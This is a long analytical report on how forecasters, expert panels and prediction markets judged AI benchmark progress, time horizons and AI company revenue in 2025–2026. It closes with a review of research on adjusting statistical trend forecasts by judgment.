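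Epoch AI's analyst also admits that he put too much weight on o3. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could solve most of both would score close to 75%. He now thinks these levels were a poor guide to which problems AI systems could solve. The faulty questions in FrontierMath's first version probably matter too. If they limited scores to 57%, no model could have reached 75%.

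### Reasons for expecting slow or fast progress

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some said only that the problems looked hard, without working out what score that implied. Others argued that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The second argument is relevant because the question asked for the best reported score, not the best system's ability. But it turned out to be wrong, because Anthropic published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 problems the company had set up, according to Cotra's review of her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Companies were also not the only source of scores, since the US government's AI safety institute had tested OpenAI's o1 on Cybench and reported 45%.

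Even a substantial chance that no company would report a new score justified only a fairly small cut to the forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the record stands because no company reports a new score. The median forecast should then fall to the 29th percentile of the scores expected if companies do report. If the forecaster would otherwise have expected about 80%, this might lower the forecast to the low 70s. A median of 62% implies either a much greater chance that no company reports or low expectations of the models.

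Respondents similarly expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report high risk in its own models. The survey asked whether the company would rate a model "high" for its ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median probability was 30%, and OpenAI did give a model that rating. Epoch AI thinks the expected reluctance explains only a small part of the low forecast, and that respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

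On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Respondents expected fast progress because they thought reasoning models suited coding tasks, companies worked hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Many therefore forecast a score close to 90%, where they thought the benchmark would stop being useful.

The argument about the S-curve is the weakest of these. A small rise in the logit raises a score p by about p(1−p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.20 at 72% and 0.11 at 88%, so the steepest part of the curve had already passed when a system scored 72%. A logit trend already accounts for the steep part, so anyone who raised a forecast based on that trend because of the curve would be counting the effect twice.

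The other two reasons were true, but progress on coding before the survey already reflected some of the same effort. Epoch AI's analyst agrees with all three arguments. Even so, the median forecast of 88% was a lot to expect of a single system. The many models that Epoch AI has tested solved 87% of the problems between them, counting every problem that at least one model solved.

### Outdated starting figures

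Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. This was the largest proportional error among the questions about AI progress.

The page listed $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. But the OpenAI figure was from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecast that applied the right growth rate to $4.7 billion would still have been 27% too low.

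The median respondent's forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion miss, and the rest is because revenue grew faster than respondents expected.

The page contained enough information to avoid much of this. It listed OpenAI's revenue as $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, so revenue was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Extending that growth for the 16 months from August 2024 to the end of 2025 gives $18 billion. Anthropic's figures, $0.1 billion in September 2023 and $1 billion at the end of 2024, extend to about $6 billion. The total is roughly $25 billion. A respondent who used the same growth rates but treated every figure as current in December would have got about $19 billion, which is $6 billion lower because OpenAI's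 figure was from August.

Some people may have thought the question meant total revenue for the year, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts that this was common. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. A Metaculus version of the question, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), stayed open until the end of 2025 and reached an estimate of $29.8 billion. Only 13 people took part and they could follow the news all year, so their accuracy mostly shows the benefit of having newer figures.

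Some of the benchmarks' starting figures were also wrong or depended on how the model was tested. The organisers did not know about o1's 45% on Cybench and told respondents that the record was 35%. In Epoch AI's analysis, o3's 72% is the record on SWE-bench Verified, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because it was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The record under their rules was 62%. This difference also explains why the record appears to fall from 72% in January 2025 to 64% in April. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 24% in OpenAI's own test but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which were used to decide the outcome.

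The next table shows each forecast recalculated by applying its implied growth to a better starting figure. For benchmarks, growth means the rise in the logit.

| Question | Figure used | Better figure | Forecast | Forecast from better figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | 51% | 43% | 40.7% |
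| Revenue | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | $16bn | $22bn | $30.4bn |

All four forecasts improve. The improvement is partly hindsight, since nobody could have known in January 2025 how o3 would do in Epoch AI's tests. The SWE-bench row also applies only to people who started from 72%. Others used the older 55%, and correcting that figure to 62% would have made an 88% forecast less accurate. Even so, errors in the starting figures seem to have mattered about as much as errors in judging the pace of progress.

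Respondents made the opposite error on another question, predicting too much change. They forecast the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls. The share had been about 0.4% for months, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. A no-change forecast would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4.

### Cotra's review of her own forecasts

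Ajeya Cotra recorded her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, and finished third in the ranking. In her review in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts were somewhat too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 made her forecast look too low within days.

Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's figure for 2024 by whatever growth she thought appropriate. A friend told her that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to that would have given about $24 billion, which she considers only somewhat too low.

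Cotra points out that she overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful AI would be in practice, the reverse of the errors people are usually warned about. Lowering her benchmark forecasts the following year to correct for this would have been a mistake. She expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers by the end of 2026, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the score had reached 94% by September. Part of that rise presumably came from corrections to the benchmark's faulty questions.

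In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten other predictions in August, about tasks such as playing video games, planning a wedding and publishing original mathematics. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while planning events and making videos were roughly on schedule. The errors in one year's forecasts did not reliably predict the direction of the next year's errors.

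### The 2026 survey

The second survey closed on 25 January 2026. Before then, the AI Futures Project announced questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. The announcement contains no forecasts from the survey. The nearest substitute is a set of markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, that copied the survey's questions. The traders are a different group from the survey's respondents and could keep changing their forecasts after January, so the medians below are not the survey's.

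One question asked for the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which is itself a fitted trend. The survey's "More Info" section explained how the organisers would calculate it. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, they fit the usual trend line to the models that set a record in the preceding 12 months. A comment on the market uses this method to get 3.7 months for the seven record-setting models in the year before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Respondents therefore had a method for calculating the current trend and had to predict whether it would speed up or slow down. The Manifold traders' median was just under 4 months, so they expected little change.

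Another question was about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra's forecast is an unusually clear example of following a trend. She noted that the record was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, which gives 169.5, and she forecast 169. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had a median forecast of about 172 in March, slightly above the trend since September 2024 and slightly below the faster recent trend. Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in Epoch AI's data, 162.5, in June, but models released since then are still to be added.

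Forecasts for Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, were soon out of date. In May, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* had a median forecast of about 68% and gave only a 16% chance to a score of 80% or more. By then, the models tested had together solved 20 of the 48 problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38%. By June, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 98.9% chance to a score of at least 80%. New models and corrected questions may both have contributed to the change, which a trend fitted in May would also have missed.

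The survey also included the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system completes a paid freelance project as well as a person did. In February the median in Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* was about 30%, but traders gave about a one in four chance to a score below 20% and about the same to a score of 50% or more. Another survey question was about a poll that asks Americans whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The odds in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* imply that drawbacks would lead by about 14 percentage points.

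The 2026 rules are stricter than most leaderboards about what counts as a score. A system may not cost more than paying people to do the same tasks, and on most benchmarks it may not submit several answers and keep the best one. Lifland, who settles unclear cases, may also count a 2026 model that someone tests only after the year ends. Forecasters should therefore be more reluctant to lower their forecasts for evaluation delays than they would be with a hard deadline.

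Revenue has again grown faster than expected. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies at the end of 2026 was $110 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would have given about $150 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

Extrapolating the trend was more accurate here than expecting a slowdown. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and that the two would be equal at about $43 billion each in August 2026. These rates imply a total of around $75 billion in July. Epoch AI warned that such fast growth often slows, and both companies had indicated internally that they expected slower growth than the trend. The companies presumably had much more information about their own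 customers and prices, yet the actual total was about a third above the trend.

### Other contests

Contests that give entrants a fitted trend for an AI benchmark are hard to find. The closest is Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a market on the longest METR time horizon of any model released by the end of that month. It listed the doubling time that each answer implied, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. A horizon of 8 hours meant doubling every 7 months, 12 hours meant 5.3 months and 24 hours meant 3.7 months. Entrants had to decide for themselves which trend to believe.

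In December 2025, the odds in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) gave a median of about 9 hours. On the market's scale for converting time horizons to doubling times, that is a doubling time of a little over six months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven. But the scale's starting point was already out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November, and a rise from there to 9 hours by the end of August implies doubling only every ten months. The scale would have misled traders who used it to check whether their forecasts were in line with the trend. METR's later estimate of about 12 hours for a February model would alone put the result at or near the top third of the traders' distribution.

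Metaculus gave forecasters news instead of a trend. In its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, 143 people forecast four benchmark records for the period before September 2026. The page listed "key factors", such as the release of a new model, and marked each with the benchmark it was likely to affect. As with the written reasons in the supermarket experiment, forecasters could see from these factors which way to move their forecasts but not how far. In August the page showed 91 for ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, and 87.4 for a newer version of OSWorld. Metaculus had by then annulled the part of the question on FrontierMath Tier 4.

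## The LEAP panel on coding scores and task length, 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute invites people to join its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whereas the AI Digest surveys were open to anyone. The panel has answered a new set of questions roughly every month since June 2025. Its median forecast was too low on a coding benchmark and almost certainly too low on METR's time horizon.

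### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Only 8% of the experts who responded worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Weighting the answers to match the invitation list hardly changed the results. However, weighting cannot add information that the respondents lacked, and laboratory employees are the most likely to know about unreleased models.

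Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. For most numerical questions, panelists forecast the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the outcome. The institute scores these forecasts with the pinball loss.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90. For the expert, that is about eight minutes per question, including the written explanation, though the timer stopped whenever panelists left the page to look something up. Few panelists can have had time to collect past scores and fit a line.

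### What the question pages showed

Murphy and colleagues reproduce the text of the first survey's page on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The page gave the best score as of 16 April 2025, which was 19% by OpenAI's o4-mini, and the share of problems an earlier model had solved at each difficulty level. It also linked to Epoch AI's chart of past scores by date. The text included no fitted line or rate of progress, so panelists who wanted a trend had to follow the link and work one out.

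The survey software let panelists enter a forecast by dragging points on a chart, which included past data where the institute had them. Panelists could extend those data by eye, but this differs from being shown a fitted trend and its forecast. The institute's announcements of the later results on coding and time horizons do not mention a fitted trend either.

Some other questions came closer to supplying one. The page on employment gave the latest annual growth in white-collar jobs, 1.61%. The median expert forecast total growth of 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, although the recent trend implied 6.8%. Panelists were evidently willing to depart far from past growth when they could see it, but it will be years before anyone knows whether this made their forecasts more accurate.

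The supplied figures were not always current. On a question about the use of AI at work, panelists saw a starting figure of 2% of working hours, taken from an early draft of a study. The later version implies about 4%.

### The FrontierMath forecast

The median expert expected the FrontierMath record to rise from 19% in April 2025 to 75% by the start of 2031, and the median member of the public expected it to reach 50%. The experts' median forecast was a rise of 2.5 in logits. The record had risen by almost as much in the previous five months, from 2% to 19%, mostly because of the arrival of reasoning models. It would have been unwise to extend that pace for years, but the median expert's forecast meant that progress would slow by a factor of about 13. By the end of 2025 the record had reached 40.7%, completing 42% of the rise in logits that the median expert expected by 2031.

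The forecast of 75% could turn out much too high or much too low, depending on which version of the problems the institute uses to judge it. Under the rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the version from April 2025. Errors in that version limited scores to about 57%, so 75% may be impossible to reach. On the corrected problems, the record had passed 75% by September 2026, more than four years early.

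### Hard coding problems

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems that its maintainers keep adding to. When researchers introduced it in 2025, the best models solved none of the hard problems without external tools. LEAP asked about the state of the art on these hard problems in a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025.

The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI had released the model nine days before the survey closed, but the score came afterwards. The record therefore reached the experts' 2030 forecast almost immediately, and the outcome for 2026 can't be lower than 33%. The institute compares this with its 2022 tournament, in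 which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

A reader of the announcement objected that the set has only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models combined.

| | Problems solved out of 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|
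| No change | 1 | 7% |
| Median expert forecast for 2026 | About 2 | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 33% |

The median expert in effect raised the no-change forecast by one problem, but the right adjustment was at least four. Fitting a trend would have helped little, because the logit of a zero score is undefined and one solved problem provides almost no history to fit.

The result gives little information about how much better GPT-5.2 is. With five successes in 15, the 95% confidence interval for the model's long-run success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. A model with a long-run success rate of 14% on such problems would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time.

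The small set is a much weaker defence of the forecast, because panelists were predicting the highest score. If ten models with a long-run success rate of 14% each attempted a set, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one of them solved five problems would be about 39%. The quarterly changes to the problems have a similar effect, because an easier set can raise the record but a harder one cannot lower it. A forecast of the record on a small, changing benchmark should therefore be higher than the forecaster's estimate of the best model's typical score.

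Panelists disagreed widely about the longer term. A quarter of the superforecasters gave median forecasts of at least 60% for 2030, almost twice the expert median. GPT-5.2's score would have surprised them much less.

### The 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

METR also calculates time horizons for a stricter 80% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that these were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons but had a similar doubling time.

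LEAP asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 in a survey that opened on 20 April and closed on 11 May. The record when it opened was 1.5 hours. There were 8.4 months left in the year, so a doubling time of seven months gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

and a doubling time of four months gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours.

The panel's median forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), were very close to the slower trend. In the table below, the third column gives the doubling time that would take the record from 1.5 hours to each median. The last column comes from a separate question about when a model would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success.

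| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

This calculation assumes the 1.5-hour record was new on 20 April. If it came from a model released two months earlier, the seven-month trend gives 4.2 hours and the four-month trend gives 9.1. The record standing at the end of the year will probably also be a month or two old, so the two delays should roughly cancel.

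On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The seven-month trend would have reached that level in late November, and the four-month trend in late August. The experts' median forecast, for a date more than seven months away, was only 18 minutes above the Mythos horizon.

Restarting the calculation from the new record gives 6.7 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 12 hours with a four-month one. Those figures are almost double what the same rule gave three weeks earlier. A forecaster who restarts the trend at every new record will forecast too high whenever the latest model is unusually good for its date, which Mythos may well have been. Refitting the line to all the recent records would be safer.

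METR's November update put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. With the fivefold ratio between 50% and 80% horizons in METR's original paper, its 80% horizon would be around 8 hours. But the ratio is not fixed. A model released in February had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, eight times the 80% record in April, and a ratio of eight would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at 5 hours. Both estimates are well above the panel's medians, and the four-month trend's 6.4 hours is about halfway between them. If the 8-hour estimate is right, models have already reached the level that the median expert expected in 2030.

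### Whether panelists followed the seven-month trend

The experts' answers about eight-hour tasks suggest that they didn't simply apply METR's long-run doubling time, although their median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 is consistent with it. At one doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours becomes 8 hours in about 17 months, which is September 2027, but the expert median was 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 would mean doubling only every 39 months. The superforecasters' medians also imply a slowdown, to one doubling every 20 months.

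The medians on different questions may come from different panelists, and some panelists may have expected METR to stop publishing comparable figures. Even so, if most of the panel had believed in the seven-month trend, the median would hardly have been 2030.

Forecasters could have arrived at about 3.4 hours in other ways. The public's median was exactly double the starting figure, and many people may simply have expected the record to double or slightly more than double. Panelists who answered after 8 May had good reason to forecast more than 3.1 hours, whatever they thought of the trend. The median could also fall between the forecasts of people who expected a fast trend to continue and those of people who expected progress to stall.

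The institute's announcement does not give reasons for the time-horizon forecasts, but panelists' explanations on earlier questions show that they differ in how they treat a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises their reasoning about how many scientific papers would mention AI methods by 2030. People with high forecasts often pointed to the rapid increase since 2015, while people with low forecasts often doubted that the past was a good guide. On AI's use of electricity, many started from projections by consultants and news organisations. If panelists were also split over whether to extrapolate time horizons, we could learn little from their median about how many of them did so.

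A panelist who used a seven-month doubling time was relying on an old figure. In January, a researcher who helped create the measure wrote for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. Sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. If that pace had continued from April, the horizon would have reached 7.9 hours at the end of the year. The same researcher warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements, so the panel was right not to treat the recent pace as exact. But the uncertainty justified a wide range around a forecast of perhaps 5 or 6 hours, between the long-run and recent trends, rather than a forecast at the slow end.

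### Forecasts by people closer to the work

METR's staff might be expected to forecast better, since they run the tests. In late 2025 one of them took a rough poll of colleagues on the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest published at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. If the probability falls linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, the median is about 22 hours.

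The forecast assumed that METR would still publish a comparable figure, which staff thought only around 60% likely because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers, and the person who ran the poll thought the group might expect slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was similar. On Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be under 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, and she guessed its actual length would be about 40 hours.

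The next table compares these forecasts with LEAP's by the doubling time each implies. For METR's staff and Cotra, the calculation starts from the release of the record-holding model in November 2025, and for LEAP, from the start of the survey.

| Forecaster | Horizon | Starting record | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | 50% | 2.7 hours | 22 hours | 4.4 months |
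| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |

The people closest to the work expected the fastest growth, and their forecasts were more accurate. LEAP's panelists forecast slower growth, even though they answered months later, when there was more evidence that growth was speeding up.

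Whether the METR staff improved their forecast by departing from the trend depends on which trend is used as the baseline. One commenter on the poll thought their forecast was far above trend, and another pointed out that there were two recent trends. Horizons had doubled every four months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, but about every seven months between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Extended to the end of 2026, the faster trend gives a horizon of about 27 hours and the slower one about 10.

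With an outcome of 40 hours, the slower baseline was two doublings too low, and the staff's forecast of 22 hours closed a little over half of that gap. Relative to the faster baseline, the staff had adjusted in the wrong direction. Cotra correctly adjusted upward from her own baseline, but by much too little.

The 40-hour figure was at about Cotra's 80th percentile, and METR's staff had given roughly a one in five chance to a figure at least that high. METR may report a higher figure before the end of the year. It had to add longer tasks before it could measure horizons that long, and Cotra had expected the additions to change the mix of tasks, so part of the gap between forecast and outcome could come from the new tasks.

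METR's staff may have had extra information. Commenters on the poll suspected that METR would soon publish a result for Claude Opus 4.5, which turned out to be 4 hours 49 minutes. With one doubling every seven months, starting from that result gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026, while starting from the older record gives 10 hours. If respondents already knew roughly how well the model had done, most of their apparent departure from the slower trend came from using a newer starting figure. That would be a sound reason to adjust, but there is no direct evidence that they knew.

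Cotra had the published Opus 4.5 result when she made her forecast, which was within two hours of the METR staff median. Anything else the staff knew therefore seems to have made little difference to their forecast. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. That access provided much better extra information than an early look at one test result, but it came too late for either forecast.

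## How to adjust a trend fit for an AI benchmark

The forecasters in these surveys and markets mostly had to decide for themselves how far to depart from a trend. Researchers have tested several ways to make these adjustments more accurate, though on sales, company earnings and simulated data rather than AI benchmarks. In *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts*, Goodwin (2002) reviews voluntary methods, which leave the final figure to the forecaster, and mechanical methods, which calculate it with a formula.

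### Averaging the model and the person

The simplest mechanical method is to average the model's forecast and the person's. If the model's forecast is 60 and the person's is 70, the average is 65, which keeps half of the person's 10-point adjustment.

Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting situations in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. In all five, combining the model's forecasts with the manager's did better than using either alone. The combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, was on average 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better of the two. But a steady bias usually doesn't affect R², so it may overstate the accuracy of managers who are always too optimistic.

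Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and recommended equal weights as the benchmark for any more sophisticated weighting scheme. In the studies they reanalysed, averaging reduced errors by about 5% for company earnings and 16% for warehouse demand. These gains are relative to the typical error of the forecasts being averaged, which is easy to beat. In the earlier example of a model that is typically off by 5 units and a person who is off by 10, the averaged forecast's error is 25% lower than the mean of the two errors but still higher than the model's.

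Averaging a trend fit's forecast with a person's makes most sense when neither is clearly better. It also works best when the person forecasts without seeing the trend fit, because someone who has seen it has probably already moved their forecast towards it, and averaging would move it again.

### Written reasons and forbidden changes

In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), Goodwin tested three ways to discourage careless changes to a statistical forecast. One kept that forecast unless the participant explicitly asked to change it, another required a written reason, and both improved accuracy. The third asked for the size of the adjustment instead of a revised forecast, and was less successful.

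Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, add that requiring a reason reduced unnecessary changes without discouraging useful ones. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" had some effect. Written reasons are useful later only if someone keeps them. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

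Because small adjustments seemed to achieve little, Goodwin and colleagues then wrote software that rejected them. They asked 130 students to forecast a product's sales over 41 months, which included nine promotions and seven months with rumours from managers. For one group, the software rejected changes of up to 31 units in steady series and 51 in noisy ones. Another group could make any change, but saw a warning if they adjusted the forecast in a month without a promotion or left it alone in a month with one. A control group had neither limits nor warnings. The table shows mean percentage errors, measured against underlying demand without the random noise.

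| Month | Unadjusted forecast | Control group | Small changes forbidden | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumour | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| All | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The ban backfired because when the software refused a small change in a rumour month, students made a larger one two-thirds of the time, and 79% of those larger changes reduced accuracy. The ban also discouraged some students from adjusting for promotions, when they should have. But measured against actual sales, which include noise, the ban made almost no difference (25.4% error, against 25.1% for the control group), so it is safer to conclude that it failed to help than that it did serious harm.

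Students who saw a warning not to adjust a forecast still adjusted it more than three-quarters of the time, because the warning appeared only after they had made up their minds. The terse message may also have been less persuasive than a colourful rumour.

The best policy in this experiment was to adjust only for promotions. If the control group had done that, its error would have been about 20.8%, lower than any figure in the bottom row. Forbidding all changes would have lost the gain from promotions. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting merchants at a spare-parts chain override the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

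### Estimating each effect separately

Fildes and colleagues describe an ideal way to combine several pieces of information. The forecaster discards any that are unreliable or irrelevant, estimates the effect of each of the rest, and adds up the effects, allowing for interactions. Some evidence supports estimating the parts separately. Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1990 study in which people who judged the level, trend and seasonal pattern of a series separately, with a computer's help, beat statistical methods. They also cite evidence that people often get the arithmetic wrong, so a spreadsheet should do the adding.

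A newer experiment is less encouraging. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, gave 188 people sales forecasts to adjust for a promotion. Half saw all the written information in one block, and the others had to open three separate categories to read it. Some people received a forecast that left out the promotion's effect and needed to rise by about 50%, while others received one that already included it and needed no change on average.

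| Forecast supplied | Information | Average adjustment | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the promotion | One block | +32% | −31% |
| Without the promotion | Three categories | +22% | −26% |
| With the promotion | One block | +11% | +95% |
| With the promotion | Three categories | +3% | +56% |

Splitting the information led participants to make smaller adjustments, which made forecasts more accurate when the right adjustment was near zero and slightly less accurate when it was large, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is also a weak test of the ideal method, because participants entered one overall adjustment rather than estimating each item's effect.

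Several people can also estimate the size of the same effect, as Harvey's contribution to Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* recommends. If three equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average has a typical error 18% smaller than one estimate alone. They should work separately. Tourism Australia's forecasting committee adjusted its model's forecasts by consensus in two rounds of meetings. OTexts reports that the results were persistently optimistic and raises the possibility that the meetings encouraged this.

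Armstrong and Collopy suggest having experts decide on an adjustment before they see the forecast, so that it cannot influence them. They knew of no study that had tested this. They had good reason to worry about the size of adjustments, because in one study of arts performances, experts adjusted in the right direction 12 times out of 15 but by so much that accuracy did not improve on average.

### Correcting a forecaster's past bias

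The statistical corrections tested on sales forecasts generally worked well, but they assume that the forecaster's bias stays the same. An AI forecaster whose predictions were too low in 2024 may well have overcompensated since. Where the bias may have changed, *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) suggests giving recent forecasts more weight when estimating the correction.

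A rising series can also make forecasts look better than they are. *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (Blanc, 2016) has an example in which forecasts and outcomes both climb steadily. Regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. Removing the shared trend reduces the slope to zero, so the forecasts captured only the trend. Benchmark scores rise in the same way, so almost anyone's forecasts will correlate with them. The forecaster should instead regress the baseline's error on the adjustment, which largely removes the trend from both variables.

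### Which reasons add information

Before adjusting the trend for some reason, a forecaster can check whether that reason was equally true while systems were setting the past records. If it was, the slope already includes its effect, and adjusting for it counts it twice. Sroginis's participants made this mistake with the promotion, even though they had been told in their instructions that the forecast was already optimal.

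| Reason | Does the trend reflect it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A company has announced a score that the data lack | No | Add the score and refit |
| Faulty questions limit the score | No | Refit with the ceiling |
| The rules on tools, attempts or cost will change | No | Estimate the effect on the current record |
| A company has scheduled a release | Mostly | Use the date to decide how far to extend the line |
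| Companies are buying more chips | Yes, unless growth has sped up | Nothing |
| The benchmark feels hard | Yes | Nothing, or count the problems no system has solved |
| Progress feels fast | Yes | Nothing, or fit the recent records separately |

A scheduled model release is the easiest information to misuse, because the trend already includes gains from new models released at the usual pace. Only the release date matters, because the trend line should stop at the last major release before the question closes.

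The two feelings at the bottom of the table are weak reasons to adjust because they don't imply a number. The questions on a fixed benchmark were just as hard for earlier systems, so earlier scores already reflect that difficulty. Some of the people who found Cybench hard forecast far too low. A feeling may become useful if the forecaster can turn it into a count. For example, a benchmark where 30% of the problems have never been solved by any system is different from one where every problem has been solved by at least one.

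A fact that could justify a change in either direction, such as a new chief scientist at the leading company, is no use either.

### A procedure for one benchmark

These findings suggest the following steps.

1. Write down the question's rules, the baseline and the baseline's usual error. To find the usual error, apply the same fitting rule to older benchmarks at the same horizon and measure the misses in logits.
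2. List the facts that the fit lacks, with a source for each. If the list is empty, keep the baseline.
3. Put every fact that can go into the fit there, and refit. Armstrong and Collopy advise producing a new forecast in such cases rather than revising the old one.
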